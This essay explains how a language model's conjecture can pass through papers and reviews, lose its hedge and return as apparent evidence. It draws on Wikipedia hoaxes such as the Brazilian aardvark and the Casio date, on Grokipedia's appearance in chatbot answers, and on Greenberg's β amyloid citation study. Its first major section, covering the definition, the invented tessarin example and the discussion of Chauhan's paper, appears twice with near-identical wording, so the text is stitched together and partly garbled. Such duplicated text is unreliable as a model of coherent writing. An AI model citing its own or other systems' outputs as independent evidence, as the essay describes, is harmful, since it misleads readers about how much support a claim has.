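# Citogenesis with language models: how a model's hypothesis can come back as apparent evidence

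## What circular citation is and where a model enters it

Citogenesis is the process by which an unsupported claim acquires a source that looks reliable. Randall Munroe coined the word, a pun on cytogenesis (the formation of cells), in his 2011 xkcd strip *Citogenesis*. The strip describes four steps. First, someone adds an invented fact to Wikipedia, such as that Steven Chu, then the US energy secretary, designed the scroll lock key as a college project. Second, a rushed writer checks Wikipedia for a summary of Chu and repeats the claim in an article. Third, Wikipedia readers, surprised by the claim, flag it for review, and an editor finds the article and cites it. Fourth, other writers see that the claim now has a real source and repeat it, and their articles become further citations.

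Munroe had some experience of this. The *Citogenesis* page on explain xkcd, a wiki about the comic, reproduces a comment he left on Wikipedia four years earlier. He had noticed people calling one of his characters "Barrel Lad", a name he never used and which seemed to have started in a Wikipedia article.

The strip shows a circular citation, which is a chain of sources that seem to confirm a claim independently but all go back to one origin. The origin is the first text, person or (lately) model output that every later statement of the claim comes from. Evidence is independent of another source if its content would not have changed just because that source had said something different. Two people who each saw a car crash are independent witnesses. If only one of them saw it and told the other, there is one witness, however sincerely the other repeats the story. Munroe's writers fail this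 test because they would all have printed a different name if the first user had typed it in place of Chu's.

### The loop with a model in it

A language model can take the place of the Wikipedia user at the start of the process and of the trusting reader at the end. The loop then has five steps. First, a model generates a conjecture. The conjecture then enters a paper, a review or a summary. It loses its hedge (the "may" or "we hypothesise" that marks it as tentative) and its provenance (the record of where it came from). Other texts cite it. Finally, a later model processes those texts and treats them as support for the conjecture.

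In an invented example, a doctoral student studying a nerve disease called Holm's neuropathy asks a chatbot what might cause it. The chatbot suggests, among other things, that a protein called tessarin may play a part, since it resembles a protein that does damage in a related disease. (Neither tessarin nor Holm's neuropathy exists.) The suggestion is reasonable, but it isn't based on any measurement of tessarin in a patient.

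The student likes the idea and writes "we hypothesise that tessarin may contribute" in the discussion section of a paper on something else, without mentioning the chatbot. The student could have stopped the loop here by leaving the sentence out. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes public text as the work of a mixed system, in which models produce drafts and suggestions, people choose what to publish, and automated ranking and curation determine what stays visible. A bad conjecture therefore has to pass through filters, but the student selected the tessarin hypothesis because it was interesting, without testing it.

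A year later, somebody writes a review of Holm's neuropathy and lists tessarin among the proteins "implicated in" the disease, citing the student's paper. The review omits the student's hedge, and the student never recorded where the idea came from. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call it uncertainty laundering when weakly supported output becomes a polished document that no longer shows the original doubt. They call it legitimacy laundering when retrieved documents lend authority to a conclusion that the cited passages do not justify. Human authors did both long before chatbots existed, and turning a hypothesis into a stated fact through citation alone is already known as transmutation.

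Three more papers then cite the review for the tessarin link, and a fourth cites the student, which brings the total to six texts. A later model draws on them when asked what causes Holm's neuropathy, and its answer is that several studies link the disease to tessarin. All six texts are real, and so is every paper they cite. But if the first chatbot had suggested a different protein, all six would name that protein instead.

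This error is harder to trace than the Wikipedia version. Wikipedia keeps a dated history of its edits, so a patient reader can often find when a false claim was added. The student's chat is private, and the student may have deleted it.

The closest published account of such a loop is *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a position paper about "AI scientist" systems, which search the literature, generate hypotheses, run experiments or simulations and draft papers. Chauhan describes "ghost evidence accumulation", in which several of these systems draw on the same skewed literature and later ones cite the outputs of earlier ones as if they were independent. In "replication laundering", one system cites another's claim as prior evidence and the claim then reappears as a confirmation, though nobody has run a new experiment. This loop has no student, so it has one fewer filter.

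Chauhan also estimates how much a single pass through such a pipeline might exaggerate positive evidence. The estimate multiplies 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for generation and 1.2 for automated evaluation, for a total of about 2.18. These values are assumptions loosely based on related studies, and multiplying them treats the three stages as independent, which Chauhan grants they probably are not. Chauhan also concedes that replication laundering, the loop itself, is supported "structurally rather than directly". The paper treats invented references in accepted conference papers as a sign that ghost evidence is already building up, but that inference seems to me to go further than the evidence supports.

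## What circular citation is and where a model enters it

Citogenesis is the process by which an unsupported claim acquires a source that looks reliable. Randall Munroe coined the word in 2011, in a strip of his webcomic xkcd, as a pun on cytogenesis, the formation of cells. The strip, *Citogenesis*, shows the process in four steps. Someone adds to Wikipedia the invented claim that Steven Chu, then the US energy secretary, designed the scroll lock key as a college project. A rushed writer checks Wikipedia for a summary of Chu and repeats the claim in an article. Surprised Wikipedia readers flag the claim for review, and an editor comes across the article and adds it as a citation. Other writers see that the claim now has a real source and repeat it, and their articles become further citations.

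Munroe had some experience of this. The *Citogenesis* page on explain xkcd, a wiki about the comic, reproduces a comment he left on Wikipedia four years earlier about the name "Barrel Lad" for one of his characters. He had never used the name, and it seemed to have started in a Wikipedia article.

The strip shows a circular citation, in which a chain of sources seem to confirm a claim independently but all go back to one origin. The origin is the text, person or, more recently, model output that every later statement of the claim comes from. Evidence is independent when its content doesn't depend on what another source said. Two people who each saw a car crash are independent witnesses. If only one of them saw it and told the other, there is one witness, however sincerely the other repeats the story. Munroe's writers are not independent, because they would all have printed a different name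 if the first user had typed one in place of Chu's.

### The loop with a model in it

A language model can replace the Wikipedia user at the start of the process and the trusting reader at the end. The loop then has five steps. A model generates a conjecture. The conjecture enters a paper, a review or a summary. It loses its hedge (the "may" or "we hypothesise" that marks it as tentative) and its provenance (the record of where it came from). Other texts cite it. A later model processes those texts and treats them as support for the conjecture.

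In an invented example, a doctoral student studying a nerve disease called Holm's neuropathy asks a chatbot what might cause it. Among other suggestions, the chatbot says that a protein called tessarin may play a part, because it resembles a protein that does damage in a related disease. (Neither tessarin nor Holm's neuropathy exists.) The suggestion is reasonable, but it isn't based on any measurement of tessarin in a patient.

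The student likes the idea and writes "we hypothesise that tessarin may contribute" in the discussion section of a paper on something else, without mentioning the chatbot. The student could have stopped the loop here by leaving the idea out. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes public text as the product of a mixed system, in which models produce drafts and suggestions, people choose what to publish, and automated ranking and curation determine what stays visible. A bad conjecture therefore has to get through several filters, but the student chose this one because it was interesting, and nobody had tested it.

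A year later, somebody writes a review of Holm's neuropathy and lists tessarin among the proteins "implicated in" the disease, citing the student's paper. The review omits the student's hedge, and the student never recorded where the idea came from. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported output into a polished document that no longer shows the original doubt. They use "legitimacy laundering" for cases where retrieved documents lend authority to a conclusion that the cited passages do not justify. Human authors were turning hypotheses into stated facts through citation alone long before chatbots existed, a process called transmutation.

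Three more papers then cite the review for the tessarin link, and a fourth cites the student. A later model, asked what causes Holm's neuropathy, draws on these four papers, the review and the student's text, and answers that several studies link the disease to tessarin. All six texts are real, and so is every paper they cite. But if the first chatbot had suggested a different protein, all six would now name that protein instead.

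This is worse than the Wikipedia version in that the error is harder to trace. Wikipedia keeps a dated history of its edits, so a patient reader can often find when someone added a false fact. The student's chat is private, and the student may have deleted it.

The closest published account of such a loop is Chauhan's *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a position paper about "AI scientist" systems, which search the literature, generate hypotheses, run experiments or simulations and draft papers. Chauhan describes "ghost evidence accumulation", in which several of these systems draw on the same skewed literature and later ones cite the outputs of earlier ones as if they were independent. In "replication laundering", one system cites another's claim as prior evidence and the claim then reappears as a confirmation, though nobody has run a new experiment. This version of the loop has no student who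 might filter out a bad claim.

Chauhan also estimates how much a single pass through such a pipeline might exaggerate positive evidence. The estimate multiplies 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for generation and 1.2 for automated evaluation, giving about 2.18. These values are assumed, loosely based on neighbouring studies, and multiplying them treats the three stages as independent, which Chauhan grants they probably are not. For the loop itself, Chauhan concedes that replication laundering has support "structurally rather than directly". The paper cites invented references in accepted conference papers as one sign that ghost evidence is already building up. These references show that reviewers let unchecked machine text through, but not that a machine's claim has come back as support for itself. Nobody appears to have published a case that follows a model's own hypothesis through all five links.

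### Training and retrieval

The six tessarin texts can reach a later model through training or retrieval. Developers may include them in the training corpus, the text from which the model learns its parameters. A retrieval system may also fetch them in response to a question, for the model to read before it answers.

Training is a slow route because the papers have to be available when developers collect their corpus, and the developers then have to train and release a model, which takes at least months. But it can spread a claim to many models. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that thousands of models draw on shared corpora. A user who asks three chatbots from three companies the tessarin question and gets the same answer each time may therefore have found only another circular citation.

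Repeating a false claim in training data does further harm. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with assertions that the Earth is flat. A model trained on it would assert the same unless it was later fixed, and every further copy in the corpus would make the problem more severe and harder to fix. Once the model's parameters have absorbed the corpus, the sources are also hard to recover. Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, considers turning estimates of a training text's influence into an actual reference an open problem.

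Retrieval can be much faster, as shown by Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI. It went online on 27 October 2025 and had 885,279 articles the next day (Paoli, 2025, in Fortune). By January 2026 The Guardian had found its content in ChatGPT's answers, and heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* also mentions Claude's answers. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* relays a report by The Verge that tools from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity had started to cite it, though it was still a minor source overall.

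So machine-written text from one company can turn up in other companies' chatbots within three months. This covers only part of the last step in circular citation, the part where the text reaches a chatbot's answers. Nobody showed that any of these passages began as a model's conjecture, or that the chatbots treated them as independent support. But according to Paoli's report, xAI uses Wikipedia material to generate Grokipedia, so a chatbot that cites both encyclopedias for one fact may be citing one source twice.

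A retrieved document still has an address, a date and a list of references, so a reader can try to trace its sources. It is also easier to correct. If a journal withdraws the student's paper, a search tool can stop returning it, whereas a trained model keeps what it learned until its developers change it. However, Kasneci and Kasneci warn that as machine-written pages multiply, retrieval may return increasingly similar sources without an immediate drop in the accuracy of answers, so the usual tests would miss the change. They call this an emerging risk and make no claim about how common it is.

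A model's hypothesis can return by an even shorter route, within one conversation, because the model's earlier answers are normally part of the text it reads before writing the next one. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compared replies to the full conversation with replies to a version that left out the model's own earlier turns. It gives examples from several fields, including mathematics, coding and research, in which an error in an early answer carried over into later ones and leaving out the earlier answers avoided it. GPT-5.2 was among the models that carried errors over. The examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do show a model taking its own output as a premise with no journal, reviewer or citation in between.

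### Invented references and model collapse

Two other faults are easy to confuse with citogenesis. The first is the fabricated reference, which cites a work that does not exist. For example, a chatbot asked for sources on tessarin may supply a plausible author, journal and year for a paper nobody wrote. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) classes inserting such references without verifying them as a form of citation fabrication, on a par with falsification. In the tessarin loop, all the papers are real, but no measurement supports the claim.

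The two faults can occur together, as when an author attaches an invented reference to a model's conjecture, but they need different checks. Looking up the title is often enough to expose a fabricated reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten models, describes a filter that requires no lookup. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% where three or more models gave the same citation, presumably because models seldom invent the same paper. That filter would mislead on the tessarin claim, because three models that learned from the same six texts will agree with each other whether or not the claim is true. The audit also found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not request them, so the fabrication it measured occurred only on request, whereas a conjecture can appear in an answer without anyone asking for sources.

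Model collapse is a loss of variety that occurs when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Cases that were rare in the original data disappear. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), researchers trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, on medical reports and had it write an equal number of synthetic ones. They trained the next generation only on the synthetic reports and repeated the process over five generations. The range of disease in the reports shrank. Citogenesis has almost the opposite effect, because it makes a rare statement common.

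The remedy for collapse is real data, and a little mathematics shows why it does not cure citogenesis. In the idealised setting of *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), retraining makes the new model's distribution over the next word, P(t+1), equal to the distribution of the data in that round, Q(t):

P(t+1) = Q(t)

Suppose that a fixed share *a* of the data always comes from real text with distribution R, and that the previous model wrote the rest. Then Q(t) = *a*R + (1 − *a*)P(t), and subtracting R from both sides gives

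P(t+1) − R = (1 − *a*)(P(t) − R)

The gap between the model and real text is multiplied by 1 − *a* each round. With one tenth real text, about 35% of the initial gap remains after ten rounds (0.9¹⁰), which fits the paper's claim that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises training. But the model converges to R, which is only the distribution of what people write. If people write that tessarin causes Holm's neuropathy, a model will learn this even if it keeps all its variety.

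Citogenesis also does not require retraining. *Technohybridism* (2026) separates the closed technical loop of model collapse from an open social loop, in which machine-made text persists because people and institutions select it. The social loop can have consequences even if no developer ever trains a model on that text. Other papers blur this distinction. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) groups both the repetition of errors and the forgetting of less prominent information under model collapse, and Chauhan likens model collapse to what happens when AI scientists' papers re-enter the corpus. The comparison is fair in that both processes are recursive, but measures that prevent collapse do not necessarily keep false claims out.

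### Systems that estimate what is true

A world-modelling system is an AI system built to estimate how probable statements about the world are, not to pursue goals. It is exposed to circular citation because it takes much of its evidence from text, which its own answers can change. The Scientist AI is one such design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the effects of the system's answers out of the current training run but allows them into the larger dataset for a later run.

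Circular citation differs from the more familiar worry about forecasts that make themselves true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) discuss such forecasts in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, using the example of an election forecast that sways voters. A conjecture about tessarin cannot change the protein. It changes only the written record, which the system then reads.

It is still acceptable for a model to guess, because tessarin might really cause Holm's neuropathy and somebody has to propose an idea before anyone can test it. Fornasiere and colleagues rely on this in their own design, where one component may generate even misleading arguments, provided that a neutral one estimates how probable the conclusions are. The mistake is counting the guess as evidence for itself. If the student had measured tessarin in patients' nerves, the result would have been primary data,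 an observation that bears directly on whether the claim is true, and it could have counted for or against the hypothesis. The six texts add no evidence to the chatbot's first suggestion. They may do harm even if the suggestion is right, because laboratories have little reason to test a link that the reviews already list as known.

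## False claims traced from Wikipedia and back

The best-documented circular citations come from Wikipedia, which keeps a public record of almost every change to its articles. Like case reports in medicine, these examples can establish that something happens and how it happened in one case, but not how common it is. In all the cases below, the false claim came from a person, years before chatbots were in wide use.

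### The Brazilian aardvark

The coati is a relative of the raccoon that lives in the Americas. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a seventeen-year-old New York student, edited its Wikipedia article to say it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". He had made up the name and added it without a citation, as a private joke. He and his brother had seen coatis at the Iguaçu Falls and mistaken them for aardvarks, which live in Africa. About a year later, he searched for the phrase and found hundreds of websites about coatis using it.

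On 21 June 2010, The Independent, the Daily Express, Metro and The Daily Telegraph ran stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. The Independent said the coati was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. The Express reported roughly ten Brazilian aardvarks in Cumbria, and Metro reported ten coatis there, which it called "a kind of Brazilian aardvark". The Telegraph's headline mentioned a study, so all four stories probably came from one document and would not have been independent sources for the name even if Wikipedia had played no part.

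The name began to appear independently supported when someone cited a newspaper article for it on Wikipedia's coati page. Books then used it, including one from the University of Chicago in 2013 and one from Cambridge University Press in 2014. In the Cambridge book, Neil Safier's chapter uses the name in a sentence about the naturalist Buffon, who was complaining that nearly every naturalist had copied one man's mistake about the number of toes on the animal's hind feet.

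Eric Randall exposed the joke in The New Yorker on 19 May 2014, and the name was removed from the Wikipedia article. The next day, on the talk page where editors discuss the article, one of them asked the others not to restore the name without a source from before 2008. An anonymous reader objected that this was using one newspaper article to prove another wrong. But Randall's article, unlike the earlier ones, included an account of who invented the name and when.

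The same reader also argued that coatis were now known online as Brazilian aardvarks, so the page should give the name and explain its history. This is a better argument, because a name becomes real if enough people use it. Wiktionary's *Brazilian aardvark* entry now quotes a 2013 headline from the Bucks Free Press, a local English newspaper, about one on the loose in Marlow. But repetition doesn't change most facts, such as the launch date of a watch.

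### The Casio F-91W

Casio launched the F-91W, a cheap digital watch, in June 1989. From March 2009, its Wikipedia article gave the year as 1991. On 25 April 2011, The Guardian reported on leaked files in which US analysts at Guantánamo Bay treated the watch as a sign of al-Qaeda, which gave journalists a reason to write about its history. *Casio F-91W*, a BBC article by Winterman published on 26 April, originally gave 1991 as the launch year. *Casio's F-91W watch*, a Guardian column published on 28 April (McGuirk, 2011), gave the same year.

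Editors suspect that the BBC took the year from Wikipedia, although nobody has proved it. The BBC article quotes the head of marketing at Casio UK, so a reader could easily assume that the launch year also came from Casio. Wikipedia's date now appeared to have independent support from a respected broadcaster that had evidently spoken to the manufacturer.

On Wikipedia's *Talk:Casio F-91W* page, somebody asked how the Mexican president could have started wearing his in 1988 if the watch came out in 1991. That was a fair question, but it would have ruled out 1989 too. In February 2019 an editor was still defending 1991. Another pointed out that a 1990 catalogue from Argos, a British retailer, listed the watch. The catalogue is much stronger evidence because it predates both the claimed release and Wikipedia, which started in 2001, so the listing couldn't have been copied from there.

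People who checked with primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989, but the BBC article made the false year hard to remove. On 15 June 2019, Phillip Moyer of KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, published an article about the error. Editors could cite that article, and they restored 1989 after the wrong year had been on Wikipedia for ten years. The BBC did not correct its own article until 6 January 2022.

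By then the false date had also changed form. Sam Talks Style's *The fascinating story of the Casio F-91W* (2021) gives 1991 as the year the watch was released outside Japan. This would reconcile the two dates, but it doesn't fit with a British catalogue from 1990.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame* correctly dates the watch to 1989, but that year may have come from Wikipedia and can't be treated as independent evidence. The piece describes the watch as still in production 30 years after its introduction, so it was probably written around 2019, when Wikipedia corrected its date.

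### Fluffle

In 2007 an editor added a claim to Wikipedia's article on rabbits that people in parts of northern Canada often call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Someone removed the claim in 2010. It came back in 2015, this time with a source dated 2011. Books published since the 2010s also use the word. In June 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit.

Deleting a false claim from Wikipedia does not remove the copies that other people made while it was there. In this case, the gap between the claim's removal and its return made it look independent of Wikipedia. An editor who saw the word added in 2015 with a source from 2011 would conclude that the source came first. To find the problem, the editor would have to search the article's history for a sentence deleted five years earlier.

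This case is a little weaker than the aardvark one, where Breves has explained what he did. The 2007 editor may have invented the word or heard somebody use it. The edit history shows when the word first appeared on Wikipedia, but not whether anyone in northern Canada had used it before.

### How an edit history proves copying

Wikipedia's edit history records the date and time of each change and the account or network address that made it. An investigator finds the edit that introduced the claim, then searches books, newspaper archives and old web pages for an earlier appearance. One genuine earlier source shows that the claim didn't start on Wikipedia. If none turns up, every later source may have taken the claim from Wikipedia.

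Sometimes comparing two dates is enough to suggest that a source took its claim from Wikipedia. In 2014 an anonymous Wikipedia editor wrote that the British comedian Dave Gorman had taken a career break for a sponsored hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When somebody questioned this, the evidence offered was a Northern Echo article from that September, published after the claim was added. Gorman denied the story on his television show in 2016.

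A source published after the Wikipedia edit may still be independent. A journalist who asked Casio in 2012 for the launch date would have been an independent source, even though the Wikipedia claim was three years old by then. Insisting on sources from before the edit, as the coati editor did, excludes copies but also any honest research done since.

Shared mistakes help to distinguish copying from independent research. Two writers can both print the right year because each looked it up, but they are less likely to arrive at the same wrong year independently. For an invented phrase such as "Brazilian aardvark", coincidence is very unlikely. The method works less well outside Wikipedia, because many web pages change without notice. The BBC's dated correction helps partly because it records what the article used to say.

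### Why Wikipedia's rule doesn't stop it

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors should not cite Wikipedia itself, websites that mirror it, or publications that rely on it as a source. An editor who knows that a newspaper took a date from Wikipedia therefore shouldn't cite the newspaper for that date.

The editor usually doesn't know whether a newspaper took a fact from Wikipedia, because journalists seldom give sources for background facts. Winterman's article gives none for the launch year. The editor can therefore apply the rule only to articles that credit Wikipedia.

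Wikipedia's ban on original research can also make such errors harder to correct. Editors have to rely on published sources, not their own investigations, so an email from Casio to an editor doesn't count, however clear it is. The rule makes sense because other readers can't check the email and anyone could claim to have received one. But because of the rule, a journalist had to publish the Casio correction before Wikipedia could readily accept it.

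### What the cases can't show

Nobody can calculate a rate from these incidents. Lists of them include only errors that somebody caught, and there is no count of how many false claims were added to Wikipedia or how many of those later appeared in newspapers.

Luck also plays a large part in which false claims are discovered. Hackaday's *Don't Believe Everything You Read* (2022) describes a hoax that began in 2012, after a university lecturer warned a class about using Wikipedia as a source. The lecturer mentioned a friend who had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alan MacMasters and his friends set out to correct the entry, then put in MacMasters's name as a joke. The Daily Mirror later listed the invention as his, and in 2013 he created an article about his supposed namesake, with a badly doctored photograph. The story spread for about a decade until a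 schoolboy noticed that the photograph looked fake, and it might still be on Wikipedia if the article had used a better photograph or none.

Some people also find errors and don't report them. In the hover text of his xkcd strip, Munroe mentions a popular science book that based much of its thesis on wildly inaccurate data that traced back to Wikipedia, but he declines to name it.

The known cases are a poor guide to how long false claims last. The aardvark claim stayed on Wikipedia for six years and the wrong Casio date for ten, but any claims that nobody has caught are still there.

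Most of the known cases concern trivia, such as a comedian's supposed job at Goldman Sachs or an extra middle name for a German politician. People may check important claims sooner, or jokers may prefer harmless subjects. Either way, it would be risky to assume that the same pattern holds for medical claims.

Circular reporting on serious subjects also happens outside Wikipedia. Before the Iraq war, several intelligence agencies passed on forged documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. A US intelligence official later told the Los Angeles Times that the story had seemed to come from many places but was the same bad information each time.

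### The same chain with a model at the start

The Wikipedia cases are good evidence that writers repeat unsupported claims without saying where they found them, and so create sources for those claims. Only some of this applies to claims that start with a language model.

| Link | Wikipedia cases | A model's conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something first states the claim | A public edit with a date | Usually a private chat, which the user may delete |
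| It enters a publication | A newspaper or book repeats it | An author puts it in a paper or review |
| It loses its hedge and provenance | The writer doesn't mention Wikipedia; the edits described here had no hedge to lose | The author doesn't mention the chatbot, and a later writer drops the "may" |
| Others repeat it | Newspapers, books and websites | Papers, reviews and summaries |
| It comes back as support | An editor adds a citation, also with a date | A model uses the texts in an answer, often with no public record |

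The middle of the chain is much the same in both columns and consists of published texts that anyone can examine. The ends are public on Wikipedia but usually private with a chatbot. Someone tracing the tessarin claim in the invented example would get back to the student's paper and probably stop there, believing the claim began with the student.

The student might not be the only person who got this suggestion. A Wikipedia edit appears on one page that everyone sees, but a chatbot can suggest the same thing to hundreds of people in separate conversations. If two of them put tessarin in their papers, neither would cite the other, and they would seem to have arrived at the idea independently. Comparing publication dates wouldn't reveal the shared source, because neither paper copied the other.

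Looking for shared mistakes wouldn't reveal copying in the tessarin case either. Sources that repeat the false Casio date can be recognized as copies because the watch came out in 1989. Nobody knows yet whether tessarin plays a part in Holm's neuropathy, so two papers that name it don't share a known error.

People can sometimes trace a claim back to a conversation. While researching *Roots* (1976), Alex Haley told a group of Gambian experts his family's story about an ancestor called Kunta Kinte, and they looked for a griot, an oral historian, who might confirm it. Haley eventually met Kebba Fofana, whose account was strikingly similar. It later emerged that Fofana wasn't a true griot and was repeating what Haley had told the experts. Discovering this depended on people who remembered the conversations. When a claim comes from a chatbot, the user may be the only person who saw the conversation,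 unless somebody kept a provenance record.

An AI-written encyclopedia could make false claims even harder to trace. Grokipedia, for example, uses Wikipedia material. If it had existed in 2018, it could have copied the 1991 date for the Casio and kept it after Wikipedia changed it to 1989. A newspaper could then have taken the 1991 date from Grokipedia, and a Wikipedia editor might have accepted the newspaper as an independent source, much as happened with "fluffle".

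Nobody appears to have documented a case from 2025 or 2026 in which a false claim went from a chatbot or an AI-written encyclopedia into a newspaper and then came back as evidence. Chatbots did repeat claims about the fake disease bixonimania, but a person invented it on purpose.

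## Citation networks in which hypotheses became facts

Investigators can use dates and reference lists to trace a claim through scientific papers, even though papers have no public edit history. They collect every paper that states the claim, note which papers each one cites in support of it, and draw these links as a claim-specific citation network. The network leaves out the papers' other citations, so it shows where authors got the claim, or at least where they said they did.

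Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, built a network of this kind for *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), following a claim about a muscle disease through papers published from 1992 to 2007. Those papers long predate chatbots, so the study covers only the middle of the loop, where a claim loses its hedge and other authors cite it, as happened with tessarin.

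### A brain protein in muscle

Inclusion body myositis is a rare muscle disease that usually begins after the age of 45. Patients slowly lose strength, especially in their fingers and thighs, and drugs that suppress the immune system do little to help. Their muscles contain both invading immune cells and clumps of protein. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015) explain in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* that researchers disagree about whether the disease is mainly inflammatory or degenerative.

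One of the proteins is β amyloid, better known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg's study examined the claim that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 articles had presented this as likely or as established fact.

A cell makes β amyloid by copying a gene into a transcript, using the transcript to make a larger precursor protein, and cutting β amyloid out of that protein. For the theory to hold, the transcript, the precursor and β amyloid must therefore all be abnormally present in patients' muscle fibres. If they are also abnormally present in every other muscle disease, they explain little about this one.

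Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and found 766 in English that might mention these molecules in connection with muscle disease. Of these, 302 dealt with amyloid and inclusion body myositis, and 242 discussed the three molecules. He copied out every statement about the claim, with its citations, and recorded whether each paper contained primary data. He classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague, Anthony Amato, checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data. The finished network had 675 citations, 636 of them supportive and 21 critical.

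To find the papers with the most authority, Greenberg used a method devised by Jon Kleinberg, which resembles the way search engines rank web pages. It gives every paper two scores. The authority score *a* is high if good guides to the subject cite the paper, and the hub score *h* is high if the paper itself cites good authorities:

a(j) = the sum of h(i) over all papers i that cite j

h(i) = the sum of a(j) over all papers j that i cites

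A computer starts with equal scores and repeats the two steps, rescaling each time, until the scores settle. The method uses only the pattern of citations, so a paper can become an authority without containing any evidence. The ten top-ranked papers all supported the claim. Four had primary data, five reported experiments on animals or cell cultures, and one was a review.

### Ten papers with data

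The four heavily cited papers with primary data all came from one laboratory, which reported finding the molecules in patients' muscle fibres. The work had serious weaknesses. The researchers didn't report how many fibres contained the molecules, and their tests couldn't reliably tell β amyloid from its precursor. Two of the papers probably presented mostly the same data without citing each other.

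Greenberg found six other papers with data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of them came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

Two more came from the same laboratory as the four supportive papers. Its researchers had found the transcript and the precursor protein in regenerating muscle fibres in all the other diseases they looked at. They had also found that immune cells invading the muscle make both of these molecules and β amyloid itself. A biopsy could therefore contain β amyloid that the muscle fibres had not made.

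Together, these ten papers received 214 citations on the claim. The four supportive papers got 94% of them, about 50 each, and the six critical papers got 6%, about two each. Greenberg calls this citation bias, meaning the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Authors left out the critical data, and he found no paper that argued against it.

The laboratory's reputation can't explain the difference, because two of the neglected papers came from the same group as the four popular ones. That group cited other primary data on β amyloid 104 times but never cited its own paper on the immune cells. Greenberg suggests a fairly innocent reason for some of this, which is that researchers can keep writing about a positive result, while there may be nothing more to say about not finding something.

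The neglect mattered because researchers used the claim to justify animal and cell models of the disease. For example, they engineered mice to overproduce the precursor protein, on the grounds that patients' muscles do the same. Greenberg found 17 papers on such models, in which 31 of the 32 citations to primary data went to the four supportive papers. Later authors then cited the models as support for the claim about patients, even though the models were based on that claim and could show only what too much precursor protein does to muscle, not whether patients have too much.

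Some authors cited critical data but misrepresented them. In one study, researchers found no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and found them in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited this study as confirming the claim. Greenberg uses the term "citation diversion" for citing a paper's content but changing its meaning.

He also simulated citation without the bias by altering the network so that every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities. This is unsurprising, because under Kleinberg's method a paper gains authority when well-connected papers cite it, and the simulation added those citations. Greenberg concludes that unbiased citation would have led to balanced belief, but researchers might also have read the critical papers and rejected them.

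### Reviews with no data of their own

Amplification occurs when papers that contain no primary data on a claim add to the citations supporting it. An author who wants to say that patients' muscles contain β amyloid can cite either an experiment or a review that mentions it. If most authors cite reviews, and reviews cite other reviews, the list of supporting papers gets longer while the evidence stays the same.

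To measure this, Greenberg counted citation paths, chains of one or more citations leading from one paper to another. By 2007 there were 220,553 supportive paths, and 63% of them went through a single review. Four reviews by one research group were on 95% of the paths, compared with 8% for four random papers. The critical data produced only 28 paths.

One of the four was a 2002 review by Askanas and Engel, *Inclusion-body myositis and myopathies*. In its abstract, they call the early overproduction of the precursor protein "our basic hypothesis" and describe the origin of the disease as "still speculative". So a review can amplify a claim even if it hedges the claim, because people who cite it can leave the hedges out.

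### From "may" to fact

The hedge was lost most clearly in a narrower claim, that β amyloid builds up early in the disease, before the other abnormalities appear. The timing matters because a cause of the damage has to come before it. Greenberg found this narrower claim in 27 papers, which gave 37 citations for it. Some authors stated it as a hypothesis, some as likely and some as fact.

One of the four popular data papers suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. In 2006 Murphy and Golde cited that paper for the claim that these deposits precede the holes that form in patients' muscle fibres. They left out the "may", although the cited paper had no experiment to justify doing so. Greenberg calls this transmutation.

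Researchers also present their own earlier hypotheses as facts. Another paper stated that "our previous studies demonstrated" the early timing and cited three papers. Two of these gave the timing only as a hypothesis, and the third didn't mention it.

That third citation is a dead end, meaning the cited document does not contain the claim attributed to it. Nine of the 37 citations for the subclaim (24%) were dead ends. Unlike a fabricated reference, a dead end passes a title search, so someone has to read the paper to notice the problem.

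Greenberg also describes "back door invention", in which authors repeatedly present conference abstracts as if they were full papers. Seven papers did this, in 17 citations to 12 abstracts. For example, one abstract appeared on page A333 of a journal supplement, and leaving out the "A" and "suppl" made it look like an article in the journal. Readers would assume that reviewers had checked its methods and data. In "title invention", a paper's title states an experimental result, but the paper reports no such experiment.

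The same habits appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 funded proposals and received nine, apparently those most relevant to the claim. Eight of the nine contained citation bias or some form of invention. Of their 23 citations to primary data, 20 were to supportive papers, two misused the study of five patients, and one acknowledged critical findings. The nine weren't a random sample, and Greenberg had no rejected proposals for comparison.

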